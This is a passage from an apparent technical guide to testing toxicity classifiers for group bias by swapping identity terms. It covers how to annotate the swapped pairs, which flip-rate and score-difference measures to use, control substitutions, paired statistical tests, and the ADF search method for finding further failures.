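- Treating the comments differently either way would be fine.

In pilot runs, the researchers found many bots and workers who had misunderstood the task, so they required workers to get nine of ten obvious pairs right before starting. They also put an obvious pair in every batch of 11 and asked for a written explanation of one answer per batch. They had chosen the obvious pairs by showing candidates to ten other workers and keeping only those on which at least eight gave the intended answer.

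| Swap | Single judgements for equal treatment | Pairs with a majority for equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 83.5% | 96.6% |
| Black and white people | 82.4% | 92.9% |
| Christians and Muslims | 88.4% | 97.9% |

Most workers wanted equal treatment for most pairs, but on an average pair, between one and two of the nine disagreed. For race, 17 of the 240 pairs had no majority for equal treatment, compared with five for religion. Some of the rejected pairs were faulty swaps, such as "black house" for "white house".

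Support for equal treatment was lower in a second set of 500 pairs, drawn at random from a larger pool. Five workers per pair predicted what the average American would think. Equal treatment received 70.9% of individual judgements and a majority in 78.8% of pairs. A likely reason for the lower support is that the pool allowed swaps across attributes, such as from gender to religion. For example, a comment that began "You boys don't go fishing" became "You Hindus don't go fishing". Workers often objected to such changes because naming the group can sound mocking. The different question probably isn't the main reason, because workers in the 720-pair study gave nearly the same answers for themselves and for the average American.

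One judgement per pair is not enough. Dorner and colleagues took 500 pairs that a single worker had judged to deserve equal treatment. Their software agreed about these pairs, but was unsure. They asked two more workers about each pair, and in 47% of cases both disagreed with the first worker.

The software was a classifier they had trained on 5,490 judged pairs, hoping to sort the rest automatically. At its strictest setting, it caught 46.6% of the pairs that people thought should not get equal treatment, but wrongly rejected 13.2% of the others. Out of 1,000 pairs like those in the second set, it would remove about 99 unsuitable pairs and 104 good ones. The share of unsuitable pairs would fall only from 21% to 14%. A current language model might do better, but the tester would have to check it against human judgements in the same way.

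Dorner and colleagues advise against using their labels directly for high-stakes decisions. The workers who provided the labels all lived in the United States and were neither experts in hate speech or discrimination law nor the people the filter would affect. Attitudes also change, so the researchers recommend repeating the judgements from time to time.

### Strict equality or attention to context

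The main argument for strict equality is that exceptions can hide bias. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* holds that a hate speech classifier, like any measuring instrument, must apply the same standard to every group. It tests classifiers on 421 HateCheck templates whose true label stays the same whichever of seven groups is named. On the hateful templates, Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for the other groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher.

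For example, Hy4 did not classify "I really can't stand women like you" as hateful, although it did when the sentence named any other group. In 22 of the 30 templates it missed, it explained the sentence about women as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but cited protected status when explaining the same sentence about another group. Only the group had changed, so these explanations did not reflect a difference in context, even if they sound as though they did. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not eliminate the difference. A tester who used only harmless seeds would have missed this bias.

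The opposing view is that the same words can do more harm to some groups than to others. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, criticize the assumption that any difference in treatment is unfair. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models rest on this assumption. They built eight new benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions where the groups should be treated differently and 1,000 where they should not. One question asks whether a jibe about taking out loans to buy food is more harmful when it is about Africans or about Europeans, and they count "Africans" as the correct answer.

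They also point out that moderators rarely just choose between removing a comment and leaving it up. Moderators also decide how urgently to escalate it and how much human attention it needs, so it matters which of two harmful comments is worse. Garg and colleagues' error analysis supports this, since their retrained model missed some attacks that the original had caught.

Wang and colleagues distinguish questions of fact, such as whether a law treats two groups differently, from questions of value, such as whether an insult to one group is worse than the same insult to another. Testers should openly state the values they rely on, because other people may reject them. Wang and colleagues accept that some users will prefer values different from their own.

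The two views need not conflict on harmless seeds. A higher score for "Some people are Muslim" than for "Some people are Christian" is a fault on either view, because if people often attack a group, that is a reason to protect it from abuse, not to hide neutral sentences about it.

For hostile seeds, a reasonable compromise is to require the same label but allow different scores. A filter that hides comments scoring above 0.5 might score "All Moroccans are troublemakers" at 0.9 and "All Dutch are troublemakers" at 0.7. It would pass the test because it hides both, and moderators who start with the highest scores would see the comment about Moroccans first. If the sentence about the Dutch scored 0.3, the filter would fail. The compromise does not work if the site's definition protects only vulnerable groups, because then the labels should differ.

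### A procedure for annotating pairs

The following procedure combines the most useful parts of these studies:

1. Write down the definition that the filter should apply, including whether it protects majority groups, and give examples of all three kinds of pair.
2. Recruit at least five annotators who know the language and country of the site's users. Include members of the groups named in the pairs.
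3. Try the instructions on 50 to 100 pairs, discuss the disagreements and revise the wording. Fryer and colleagues did this twice before their main study.
4. Show the two texts in random order, without the classifier's scores, and offer Dorner and colleagues' four answers. Ask for a short reason whenever an annotator chooses anything other than equal treatment.
5. If at least four of five annotators choose equal treatment, put the pair in the main test. If at least four choose the same text as more deserving of deletion, mark the pair as asymmetric. Mark all other pairs as contested.
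6. Ask two more annotators about each contested pair. Move it to another class only if at least five of the seven agree.

The tester should not simply discard pairs that annotators disagree about. Fryer and colleagues used two raters and a tiebreaker, and dropped any rating on which all three differed. That is reasonable for comparing ways of generating text, but in a bias test it could remove the cases that matter most. The tester should also check who disagrees. If most Muslim annotators object to a pair and most others do not, a majority vote would hide the objection whenever Muslims are a minority of the annotators.

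High raw agreement can also be misleading, because most pairs get the same answer. Suppose that two annotators each choose equal treatment 90% of the time. Even if they answered independently, they would agree on at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, or 82% if they had only one other answer to choose from. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the annotators agree on 88% of pairs and chance would give 82%, κ is 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.33. An agreement of 88% sounds high, but a kappa of 0.33 suggests that the instructions need more work or that people really do disagree.

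Suppose annotators sort 400 pairs into 300 that deserve the same answer, 40 asymmetric and 60 contested. The classifier gives the two texts different labels in 18 of the 300 pairs and 12 of the 60. The main failure rate is 18 ÷ 300, or 6%. Dorner and colleagues mention a stricter option: requiring equal treatment if even one participant thinks fairness demands it. If every contested pair meets that condition, the rate becomes 30 ÷ 360, or 8.3%. The tester should report both rates.

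For the 40 asymmetric pairs, the tester checks whether the classifier gave the higher score to the text that annotators found more deserving of deletion. If it did in 34 pairs, the other six are also errors, and a flip rate would not have revealed them. The contested pairs flip 20% of the time, compared with 6% for the agreed pairs, so the tester should publish the contested pairs, with the annotators' reasons, for readers to judge.

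## Scoring the pairs

The tester first sets aside the pairs that don't need to get the same answer. Each remaining pair has two scores and two labels, so the tester can count how often the labels differ or measure how far apart the scores are. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same classifier, and both depend on details such as the threshold and the length of the word list.

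### Label flips

Let y(x) be the label of a text x, 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. Testers count label flips in two ways:

- flip rate per pair = pairs with y(x) ≠ y(x′) ÷ all pairs
- flip rate per seed = seeds with at least one such pair ÷ all seeds

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested how 11 language models made decisions such as whom to interview for a job. They made one swapped version of each case, so their two rates were the same. Zhang and colleagues made many versions of each comment and reported the rate per seed. A single flip violates what Chen and colleagues call causal fairness, however small the change in score that caused it.

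In Garg and colleagues' example, "Some people are Muslim" scored 0.46, and the sentences with "Jewish" and "Christian" scored 0.28 and 0.04. If each sentence serves as a seed in turn, the flips depend on the threshold as follows:

| Threshold | Labelled toxic | Pairs that flip | Seeds with a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.4 | Muslim | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.25 | Muslim, Jewish | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
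| 0.03 | All three | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For the Muslim seed, neither pair flips at a threshold of 0.5, but both flip at 0.4. Lowering the threshold by 0.1 raises the flip rate per seed from 0% to 100% without changing the classifier.

The tester should use the threshold the filter uses in service. If nobody has chosen one yet, the flip rates at several thresholds are more informative than the rate at 0.5 alone. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services and recommended that providers give better guidance on setting thresholds, so some customers probably choose theirs with little guidance.

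The flip rate does not show which group the classifier treats more harshly, so the direction of the flips matters too. Suppose 20 pairs flip when "Christian" and "Muslim" are swapped. If the classifier labels 17 toxic only in the Muslim version and three only in the Christian version, it is harsher on texts about Muslims. If the split is ten and ten, it is erratic but does not favour either religion.

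### Differences in score

The counterfactual token fairness (CTF) gap uses scores instead of labels. For one seed x with n counterfactual texts, it is

gap(x) = (1/n) Σ |f(x) − f(x′)|, summed over every x′ in Φ(x).

The gap for a dataset is the average of gap(x) over all seeds with at least one valid counterfactual text. For the Muslim seed, gap(x) is (0.18 + 0.42) ÷ 2 = 0.30.

The gap does not depend on a threshold, but it is related to flips. Two labels differ exactly when the threshold lies between the two scores, so if someone picked a threshold at random between 0 and 1, the chance of a flip would equal the difference in score. A gap of 0.30 means that the seed's flip rate per pair, averaged over all possible thresholds, is 30%. This average is a reasonable summary for a tester who does not know the threshold, but a poor guide to a filter that removes only comments scoring above 0.9,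 because none of these sentences would flip at that threshold.

An average also doesn't show how the differences are distributed. Swapping the word might change every score by 0.05 in one classifier, while in another it changes 5% of scores from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest the same. Both have an average gap of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, the label changes for 5% of the second classifier's pairs, but for the first classifier it changes only where a score was already close to 0.5. Reporting the largest differences, or the share of pairs that differ by more than 0.2, would distinguish the two.

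Because the gap ignores signs, it does not reveal which group the classifier treats worse. The signed difference for a group g does:

signed(g) = average of f(x with g) − f(x with h), over all seeds and all other groups h.

| Group | Score | Gap | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Christian | 0.04 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The Christian sentence has the largest gap but the lowest toxicity score of the three, so a reader who saw only the gaps might wrongly conclude that Christians fare worst. The signed difference can also mislead. It is close to zero for "Jewish" because the Jewish sentence scores well below the Muslim one and well above the Christian one, and these differences nearly cancel out. A tester with only a few groups can avoid the problem by publishing the difference for every pair of groups.

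The tester can compare every version of a text with every other, instead of comparing each copy only with the seed. For the three sentences about religion, the average difference is then (0.18 + 0.24 + 0.42) ÷ 3 = 0.28. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, compared all versions this way for both labels and scores when they tested 18 language models that grade customer-service calls.

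The choice of pairs matters most when the classifier treats one group differently from the rest. Suppose a text has ten versions and the classifier labels only the one about Muslims toxic. If the seed is about Muslims, all nine pairs that include it flip. If the seed is about any other group, only one of its nine pairs flips. Comparing all versions with each other gives 9 flips in 45 pairs, or 20%, whichever group the seed mentions.

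### Sensitivity, deviation and range

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, replaced pronouns in online comments with the names of controversial public figures. They proposed four measures, which work equally well for names of groups. Here x is the original text and xₙ is the same text with the name n:

- **Score sensitivity** is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all texts, for one name. It keeps its sign.
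- **Score deviation** is the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across the names, averaged over the texts.
- **Score range** is the highest f(xₙ) minus the lowest, averaged over the texts.
- **Label distance** is 1 − |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|, averaged over the names, where A is the set of texts labelled toxic before the replacement and B the set labelled toxic after it.

For the three sentences about religion, the deviation is 0.17 and the range is 0.42. The range is also the share of all thresholds at which the seed flips at least once, in this case the thresholds between 0.04 and 0.46.

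Prabhakaran and colleagues tested a toxicity model on 1,000 comments from each of four sources. The average range was between 0.10 and 0.12, but the deviation was only about 0.02, so a few extreme names probably accounted for much of the range. On comments from Reddit, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02.

The label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. These figures look much worse than most flip rates because they have a smaller denominator. Suppose a filter labels 50 of 1,000 comments as toxic before a swap and 50 after it, with 40 in common. Twenty labels have flipped, so the flip rate is 2%. The label distance is 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 0.33, because it leaves out the 940 comments labeled harmless both times. The label distance better measures how stable the set of removed comments is, but it isn't comparable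 with a flip rate.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also found that scores moved more when the original score was low (a correlation of −0.48). Garg and colleagues' model showed the same pattern on template sentences but the opposite on forum comments. The mix of toxic and harmless seeds therefore affects the overall gap, which is another reason to report results for toxic and harmless seeds separately.

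### Choosing among the measures

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing. They found 26 measures that met their criteria and fitted 22 of them into three families:

| Family | What it compares | Examples | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Every group with every other group | Average difference over all pairs | How much do the groups differ from one another? |
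| Background | Each group with a reference, such as the original text or a majority group | CTF gap, score sensitivity | Does the classifier treat this group differently from the reference? |
| Multi-group | All groups at once | Score deviation, score range | Does the attribute have any effect? |

Label distance is one of the four measures that don't fit any of the families. Sentences made from templates have no original version to use as a reference, so Czarnowska and colleagues converted the CTF gap into a pairwise measure for their own tests.

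Some researchers suggest choosing measures that match the question and the likely harm, rather than reporting every available one, and including at least one based on labels and one based on scores. For a comment filter, the flip rate per pair and the signed difference for each group are a good minimum, because they show how often the outcome changes and which groups are worse off.

Czarnowska and colleagues also warn against relying on ratios. Scores of 0.002 and 0.001 have a ratio of 2, though no user would notice the difference, while 0.9 and 0.6 have a ratio of only 1.5. They warn about averages across groups too. If a classifier scores one of ten religions 0.4 higher than the other nine, only 9 of the 45 pairs show a difference, and the average over all pairs is 0.08. A separate result for each group would reveal the problem.

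### How a longer list raises the failure rate

The flip rate per seed rises with the number of words on the list, even if the classifier is no more biased. If each swap flips the label with probability p, and the swaps are independent, the probability of at least one flip among n alternatives is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the flip rate per pair is 0.1% (p = 0.001), a list of ten religions gives nine alternatives per seed, and 0.9% of seeds have at least one flip. At the same rate, a list of 160 countries gives 159 alternatives, and 14.7% of seeds have at least one flip.

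Independence is an illustrative assumption. In practice, a text that scores close to the threshold may flip with many different words, so flips tend to cluster in the same seeds. With 159 alternatives and a flip rate of 0.1% per pair, the share of seeds that flip at least once could range from 0.1%, if the seeds that flip do so with every alternative, to 15.9%, if no seed flips more than once.

The score range has the same weakness, since adding a word can widen it but never narrow it. Measures that add up one difference per group without dividing by the number of groups also have this weakness. Czarnowska and colleagues criticize two well-known measures from Dixon and colleagues for this reason.

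The simplest remedy is to report the flip rate per pair as well. To compare attributes by the rate per seed, the tester can draw the same number of alternatives for each attribute, such as nine at random from the 159 countries. If only one country flips a seed, a random nine will include it 5.7% of the time (9 ÷ 159), which lowers the rate per seed.

### The flip counts on Wikipedia comments

Zhang and colleagues' results show how much these details matter. The table gives their counts for one of the networks trained on Wikipedia comments, a type called an LSTM, before they searched for further failures:

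| Attribute | Seeds that flipped | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 31 of 1,000 | 3.1% | 2.2% to 4.4% |
| Ethnicity | 117 of 1,000 | 11.7% | 9.9% to 13.8% |
| Race | 24 of 450 | 5.3% | 3.6% to 7.8% |
| Religion | 29 of 358 | 8.1% | 5.7% to 11.4% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which Basu and Chakraborty also used. For a rate p̂ among n seeds, with z = 1.96 for 95%, it is

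(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

The Wilson interval works even when few or no seeds flip, unlike the simpler p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). If none of 100 seeds flips, the simpler formula gives an interval of zero width, whereas Wilson's gives 0% to 3.7%. Both formulas assume that the seeds are a random sample of the comments the tester cares about.

The intervals for race and religion overlap, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in nine. The difference between country and ethnicity is far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison may not be fair, because Zhang and colleagues give the length of only the country list.

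If the list of ethnicities was shorter, the true contrast is greater than it appears in the table. With 40 ethnicities, and again assuming independence, a flip rate per pair of about 0.02% would produce the result for country, and about 0.32% the result for ethnicity. Ethnicity would then be 16 times as likely to flip as country per pair, compared with about four times as likely per seed.

### Control substitutions

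A label may flip only because the classifier is sensitive to almost any edit. A control substitution measures this sensitivity by swapping words that name no protected group. In "Our Muslim neighbours walk to the mosque every week", the tester could change "week" to "month" and keep "Muslim" and "mosque".

*Compared to What?* shows why controls are necessary. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed the answer of the language model DeepSeek-R1 14.9% of the time, while merely rewording a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time.

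The control should change about as much text as the swap does. In the same study, the flip rate of a small Llama model on one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded tokens rose from 5% to 60%. A one-word swap therefore needs a one-word control, and a swap that replaces both "Muslim" and "mosque" needs a two-word control. The number of controls should also match the number of swaps, since nine religious swaps have more chances to cause a flip than a single control.

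Basu and Chakraborty used 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, such as "significant" and "substantial". Decisions flipped in about 5% of these pairs. Swaps of names and other demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, so the average gives no evidence of demographic bias. But each model needs its own control rate. Three of the 11 models changed fewer than 1.5% of their decisions across all the swaps in the study, so their rate of random flips is probably well below 5%, and a real bias in one of them could easily stay under 5% too.

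Another proposed score is the "win rate", the share of cases in which the swap causes more flips than 20 random word changes of the same length. A win rate above 55% is meant as evidence that the swap itself matters. But under the formula, only a case that flips can count as a win, so the win rate can never exceed the flip rate. Even swaps of credentials, which had the largest effect, flipped only 5.8% of decisions, so none of the swaps could reach the 55% threshold. A paired test is a better way to compare the swap with random changes.

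A comparison with controls can still miss a real bias if a control rewording changes the meaning of the text, because this raises the control flip rate. *Compared to What?* therefore advises reading a result that is not significant as "indistinguishable from the control", not as proof that the model is unbiased. The raw flip rate also matters to users, because a person whose comment is removed over one word is no better off if a harmless synonym would have had the same effect.

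### Paired tests

To compare the swap with the control, the tester can use McNemar's test, which considers only the seeds that one edit flips and the other doesn't. Suppose 500 seeds each get one religious swap and one control. The religious swap flips 32 seeds and the control flips 16, including eight that both flip. That leaves 24 seeds that only the religious swap flips and eight that only the control flips. If the two kinds of edit were equally disruptive, each of these 32 seeds would be equally likely to fall in either group. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would then occur only 0.7% of the time, so the religious words probably have an effect of their own.

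Scores can reveal an effect that labels miss. For each seed, the tester calculates

Dᵢ = |f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)| − |f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ″)|,

where xᵢ′ is the copy with the swap and xᵢ″ is the control. A paired t-test then checks whether the average D is greater than zero by dividing it by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the Dᵢ and n is the number of seeds.

In simulations, *Compared to What?* found that tests based on each text's probabilities were far more likely to detect an effect than tests based on flip rates. In its study of biographies, for example, changing a biography from male to female reduced the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that Qwen3-32B would choose "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5. The shift was consistent, but it produced only 0.7 percentage points more flips than rewording did, because most scores were far from the point at which the answer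 changes. Some providers don't make these probabilities available, in which case the tester has to rely on labels.

Small samples are another common problem. An 80% chance of detecting a true flip rate of 10% against a control rate of 5% requires roughly 150 to 200 cases, though Basu and Chakraborty state that 50 are enough. With 50 cases, an exact binomial test at the usual 5% level requires at least six flips, and a model with a true rate of 10% reaches six only 38% of the time.

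### Copies of one seed are not independent

One thousand seeds with 159 copies each give 159,000 pairs, but these carry far less information than 159,000 independent pairs would. All the copies of a seed share its wording, so if one flips, others are more likely to flip. A standard approximation estimates the equivalent number of independent pairs by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of copies per seed and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 159 and a modest ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 32.6, so the 159,000 pairs are equivalent to about 4,900 independent ones.

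As with templates, the solution is to treat the seed as the unit of evidence. One method, the bootstrap, resamples seeds with all their copies, perhaps 1,000 times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Another method is the sign-flip test, which *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) applies to experiments on how a language model represents demographic identity. Each experiment had 12 pairs of personas with 20 questions per pair, and the analysis treats the 12 pairs as the units, not the 240 answers. To use the method on comments, the tester calculates one signed difference per seed, such as the Muslim score minus the Christian score. If the group made no difference, each result would be equally likely to be positive or negative. A program randomly reverses the signs many times and checks how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

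### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten religions form 45 pairs. If a tester checks each pair at the 5% level, an unbiased classifier will produce about two statistically significant differences by chance. With 160 countries, there are 12,720 pairs and about 636 false positives. Comparing each country with the average of the others reduces the number of tests to 160.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 45 pairs, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ 45, or about 0.001. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) describes 720 McNemar tests of whether language models' exam answers depended on a persona's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Only five differences were significant before correction, and two after it. Chance alone could have produced up to about 36, so the five were weak evidence even before correction.

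Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, which makes it strict when there are many tests. Basu and Chakraborty ran 330 tests and used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k ÷ m. The first k results count as significant. For p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four results pass, whereas only the first would pass under Bonferroni.

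A statistically significant difference can still be tiny. In Czarnowska and colleagues' tests of sentiment classifiers, nationality showed the least bias of the seven attributes, yet the differences between groups of countries were significant in both models. Testers should therefore report the size of each difference with its p-value.

### What to report

Testers also need to set their pass mark before they see the results. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write about Christian and Muslim men and women, and counted texts with stereotypical keywords. The rate for the worst-affected group was 23% when the model continued a story and 4% when it wrote a personnel memo. Under a rule that fails any model above 5%, the same model fails with the stories and passes with the memos. Vladimirova and colleagues propose a standard "Fairness Card" that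 would disclose such choices. For a swap test, the report should state:

1. the version of the classifier, the date of the test, and the threshold and who chose it;
2. the full word list, the number of alternatives for each attribute and the rules for replacing words;
3. the source of the seeds, how the tester selected them, and how many there were for each group and true label;
4. how many pairs the tester removed as invalid, asymmetric or contested;
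5. flip rates per pair and per seed, the CTF gap and the signed difference for each group, with harmless and toxic seeds apart;
6. the same measures for the control substitutions;
7. the intervals, the unit of evidence, the number of comparisons and any correction for them;
8. the pass mark, and how the tester counted refusals or unreadable answers.

The main result might read as follows (the figures are invented): "We tested 800 harmless comments about religion, each with four alternatives, using the site's threshold of 0.6. The label flipped in 2.3% of pairs and 6.1% of seeds, compared with 0.6% and 2.0% for control words. Comments scored 0.07 higher on average when they named Muslims than when they named other groups (95% interval 0.05 to 0.09, resampling by seed)."

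## Searching for further failures

Most unedited seeds pass the test. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, swapping the sensitive token flipped the label of 2.2% to 11.7% of seeds, depending on the attribute and the classifier. To find more failures, a tester can first change some of the other words, for example "many" to "several", and then swap the sensitive token in the edited text.

Editing the other words in a sentence can reveal a difference in treatment that did not show in the labels. Suppose a filter with a toxicity threshold of 0.5 scores a comment 0.42 when it names Muslims and 0.30 when it names Christians. The filter labels both versions harmless, so the pair passes the test. If the tester replaces "annoying" with "irritating" in both versions and each score rises by 0.1, the gap is still 0.12, but the filter now labels the Muslim version toxic (0.52) and removes it, while it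 labels the Christian version harmless (0.40) and leaves it up.

Zhang and colleagues want many failures because a large and varied collection shows which kinds of text a classifier is biased on, and because the failures can serve as extra training data to correct the bias. A few dozen flipped seeds may not be enough for either purpose.

The first search tools worked on tables of personal data. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (2018) introduced Aequitas, which samples records at random until it finds failures and then looks for more among similar records. Up to 70% of the records it generated were failures. A program can add one to a person's weekly working hours and still have a plausible record, but a random new word usually spoils a comment, so a search tool for text needs a way to pick words that fit.

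### How ADF works

Zhang and colleagues' tool, ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder), keeps the two phases of Aequitas but uses gradients to choose the edits. The classifiers they tested represent each word as a vector of 50 numbers. The gradient for a word measures how fast the classifier's output changes as each of these numbers changes, so replacing a word with a large gradient could change the output a lot.

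The first phase, which they call global, tries to turn each seed that passes into one that fails:

1. ADF tries every swap of the sensitive token. If one flips the label, the seed is already a failure and the search moves on to the next seed.
2. If none does, ADF picks the counterfactual text whose output differs most from the seed's.
3. It calculates the gradients for both texts and finds the non-sensitive word for which they differ most.
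4. It looks up the ten words most similar to that one and picks the replacement that best matches the direction of the seed's gradient. This should push the text towards the threshold.
5. It makes the same replacement in both texts and returns to step 1, for up to ten rounds.

The measure in step 3 is

impact(w) = the largest value of |gₖ(w) − g′ₖ(w)|,

where g(w) and g′(w) are the gradients for the word w in the seed and in the counterfactual text, and k runs over the 50 numbers. To take an invented example with only two numbers per word, suppose "clearly" has gradients of (0.50, −0.10) in the seed and (0.10, 0.00) in the counterfactual text. The differences are 0.40 and 0.10, so its impact is 0.40. If "list" has gradients of (0.05, 0.02) and (0.04, −0.01), its impact is only 0.03, and ADF replaces "clearly".

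ADF uses both texts because an edit that changes their scores equally may move both across the threshold, so their labels still match. If the scores are 0.40 and 0.45, an edit that adds 0.20 to each causes both texts to be labeled toxic. An edit that adds 0.02 to the first and 0.08 to the second gives 0.42 and 0.53, so only the second is labeled toxic. On average, ADF found about 22% more failures in this phase than an ordinary attack that tries only to change one text's label.

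The second phase, which they call local, starts from the known failures and looks for more nearby. Here ADF prefers words that hardly affect the output, because it wants the two labels to stay different. It picks each non-sensitive word with a probability proportional to

1 ÷ (largest |gₖ(w)| + largest |g′ₖ(w)|),

and replaces it with one of its ten similar words at random. If a text had only two such words, with sums of 0.50 and 0.05, their weights would be 2 and 20, and ADF would pick the second word 91% of the time. It makes up to 1,000 edited texts around each known failure and tests every one.

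### What the search found

Zhang and colleagues ran ADF on Wikipedia Comments and Jigsaw Comments. For each collection they trained two small recurrent networks, an LSTM and a similar type called a GRU, which process a text word by word. Each had three layers of ten units. They tested each of the four networks on four protected attributes, making 16 tests. The Wikipedia networks classified 89.9% and 90.7% of comments correctly. If toxic comments were as rare in this test as in the Jigsaw team's earlier sample (9.6%), a program that called every comment harmless would have reached 90.4%.

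Search tools built for tabular data do not work on text, so Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with random editing, which replaces a randomly chosen word with a random pick from similar words. In the first phase, ADF turned 4.4 times as many passing seeds into failures as random editing did. After both phases, it had produced 2.68 times as many discriminatory samples. In the second phase, 91.7% of the distinct texts ADF made were failures, compared with 82.7% for random editing.

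ADF's advantage over random editing is much smaller on text than its advantage on tabular data, where it found nearly 25 times as many failures as Aequitas. The advantage on text also mostly disappears when the methods are compared by time. ADF took about 20 minutes on average to produce 5,000 discriminatory samples from comments, and random editing took slightly less. Random editing was faster in ten of the 16 tests because calculating gradients for a long comment is slow.

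A more thorough version of ADF tries all ten replacements for every non-sensitive word instead of choosing one word first. It found more than twice as many failures in the first phase (4,947 against 2,105 over the 16 tests), but each round took 3.95 seconds instead of 0.83.

### How many of the failures are separate?

For ethnicity in the Wikipedia LSTM, ADF produced 261,746 discriminatory samples from 1,000 seeds, and random editing produced 128,174. Most of these samples are small variations on a few comments.

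In that test, 117 seeds flipped without any editing. ADF's first phase added 166 failures and random editing's added 29. The second phase therefore seems to have started from 283 texts for ADF and 146 for random editing:

| | ADF | Random editing |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that flipped unedited | 117 | 117 |
| Failures added in the first phase | 166 | 29 |
| Starting texts for the second phase | 283 | 146 |
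| Discriminatory samples at the end | 261,746 | 128,174 |
| Samples per starting text | about 925 | about 878 |

The last row is inferred from the published counts; Zhang and colleagues do not report it. If it is right, the gradients helped mainly in the first phase, by finding almost twice as many starting texts. After that, the two methods found nearly the same number of failures per starting text. Across all 16 tests, the same calculation gives ADF 2.38 times as many starting texts on average, which accounts for most of the factor of 2.68.

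The yield per starting text is also close to the limit of 1,000 that Zhang and colleagues set. For the same classifier, a limit of 100 would have cut the total for ethnicity to about a tenth, and a limit of 10,000 might have raised it above two million.

The samples in the total are all distinct, but two of them may differ by only one word. In Zhang and colleagues' example, changing "many" to "several" in a known failure produces another one. Somebody diagnosing the classifier learns almost nothing from the second text. For most purposes, it is better to count the original comments that led to a failure, of which there are at most 283 here.

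Tools also count failures differently. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes the goal as finding as many unique failures as possible. It counts both texts in a failing pair, so if an original pair and an edited version of it both fail, the total rises by four. To compare two tools, a reader needs to know whether each one counts texts or pairs, and how many edits it made.

### Failures found and the failure rate

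A search changes the meaning of a percentage as well as the size of a count. Zhang and colleagues' results for ethnicity in the Wikipedia LSTM lead to at least five different figures:

| What the tester counts | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that flip unedited | 117 of 1,000 | 11.7% |
| Seeds that flip unedited or after random edits | 146 of 1,000 | 14.6% |
| Seeds that flip unedited or after ADF's edits | 283 of 1,000 | 28.3% |
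| The same with the more thorough version of ADF | 540 of 1,000 | 54.0% |
| Edited texts near known failures that flip | 261,746 of about 276,000 | 94.9% |

Only the 11.7% figure estimates how often a swap changes the label of a real comment. The next three figures describe how close the seeds are to a failure. For example, ADF found a text whose label changes after a swap within ten rounds of editing for 28.3% of seeds. This share rises as the search improves, so a higher figure may reflect a better search tool rather than a worse classifier.

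Failure rates from the second phase, which tests only texts near known failures, can hide real differences between attributes. Among unedited seeds, ethnicity failed almost four times as often as country (11.7% against 3.1%). In the second phase, the rates were 94.9% for ethnicity and 92.1% for country, so a reader who saw only these would think the classifier treats the two attributes much alike.

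If nothing flips in a sample of 1,000 unedited seeds, a search can still help the tester judge whether the classifier is unbiased or its scores just happened to lie far from the threshold. If one or two sensible edits produce a failure, the second explanation is at least partly right. Finding no failure would be weaker evidence that the classifier is unbiased, because the tool may have tried the wrong edits.

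### The edit from "Jews" to "Gypsies"

ADF's results also depend on which words it treats as ordinary. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, ADF treated only "African" as a sensitive token. It replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies", a name often taken as a slur, as an ordinary word change, and swapping "African" then flipped the label.

The resulting pair still tests the change to "African", since both texts contain "Gypsies" and the flip comes from that change. ADF chose to change "Jews" because, according to the gradients, it had the most impact on the result of all the words ADF was free to change. A tester looking for ethnic bias would want to know that the name of another ethnic group had this much influence, but ADF used the word to move the score and recorded only the flip for "African".

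The second phase starts from the edited text, so hundreds of further samples may also contain "Gypsies". If the developer adds some of them to the training data, the classifier learns from comments whose offensiveness a program has changed and whose labels nobody has checked.

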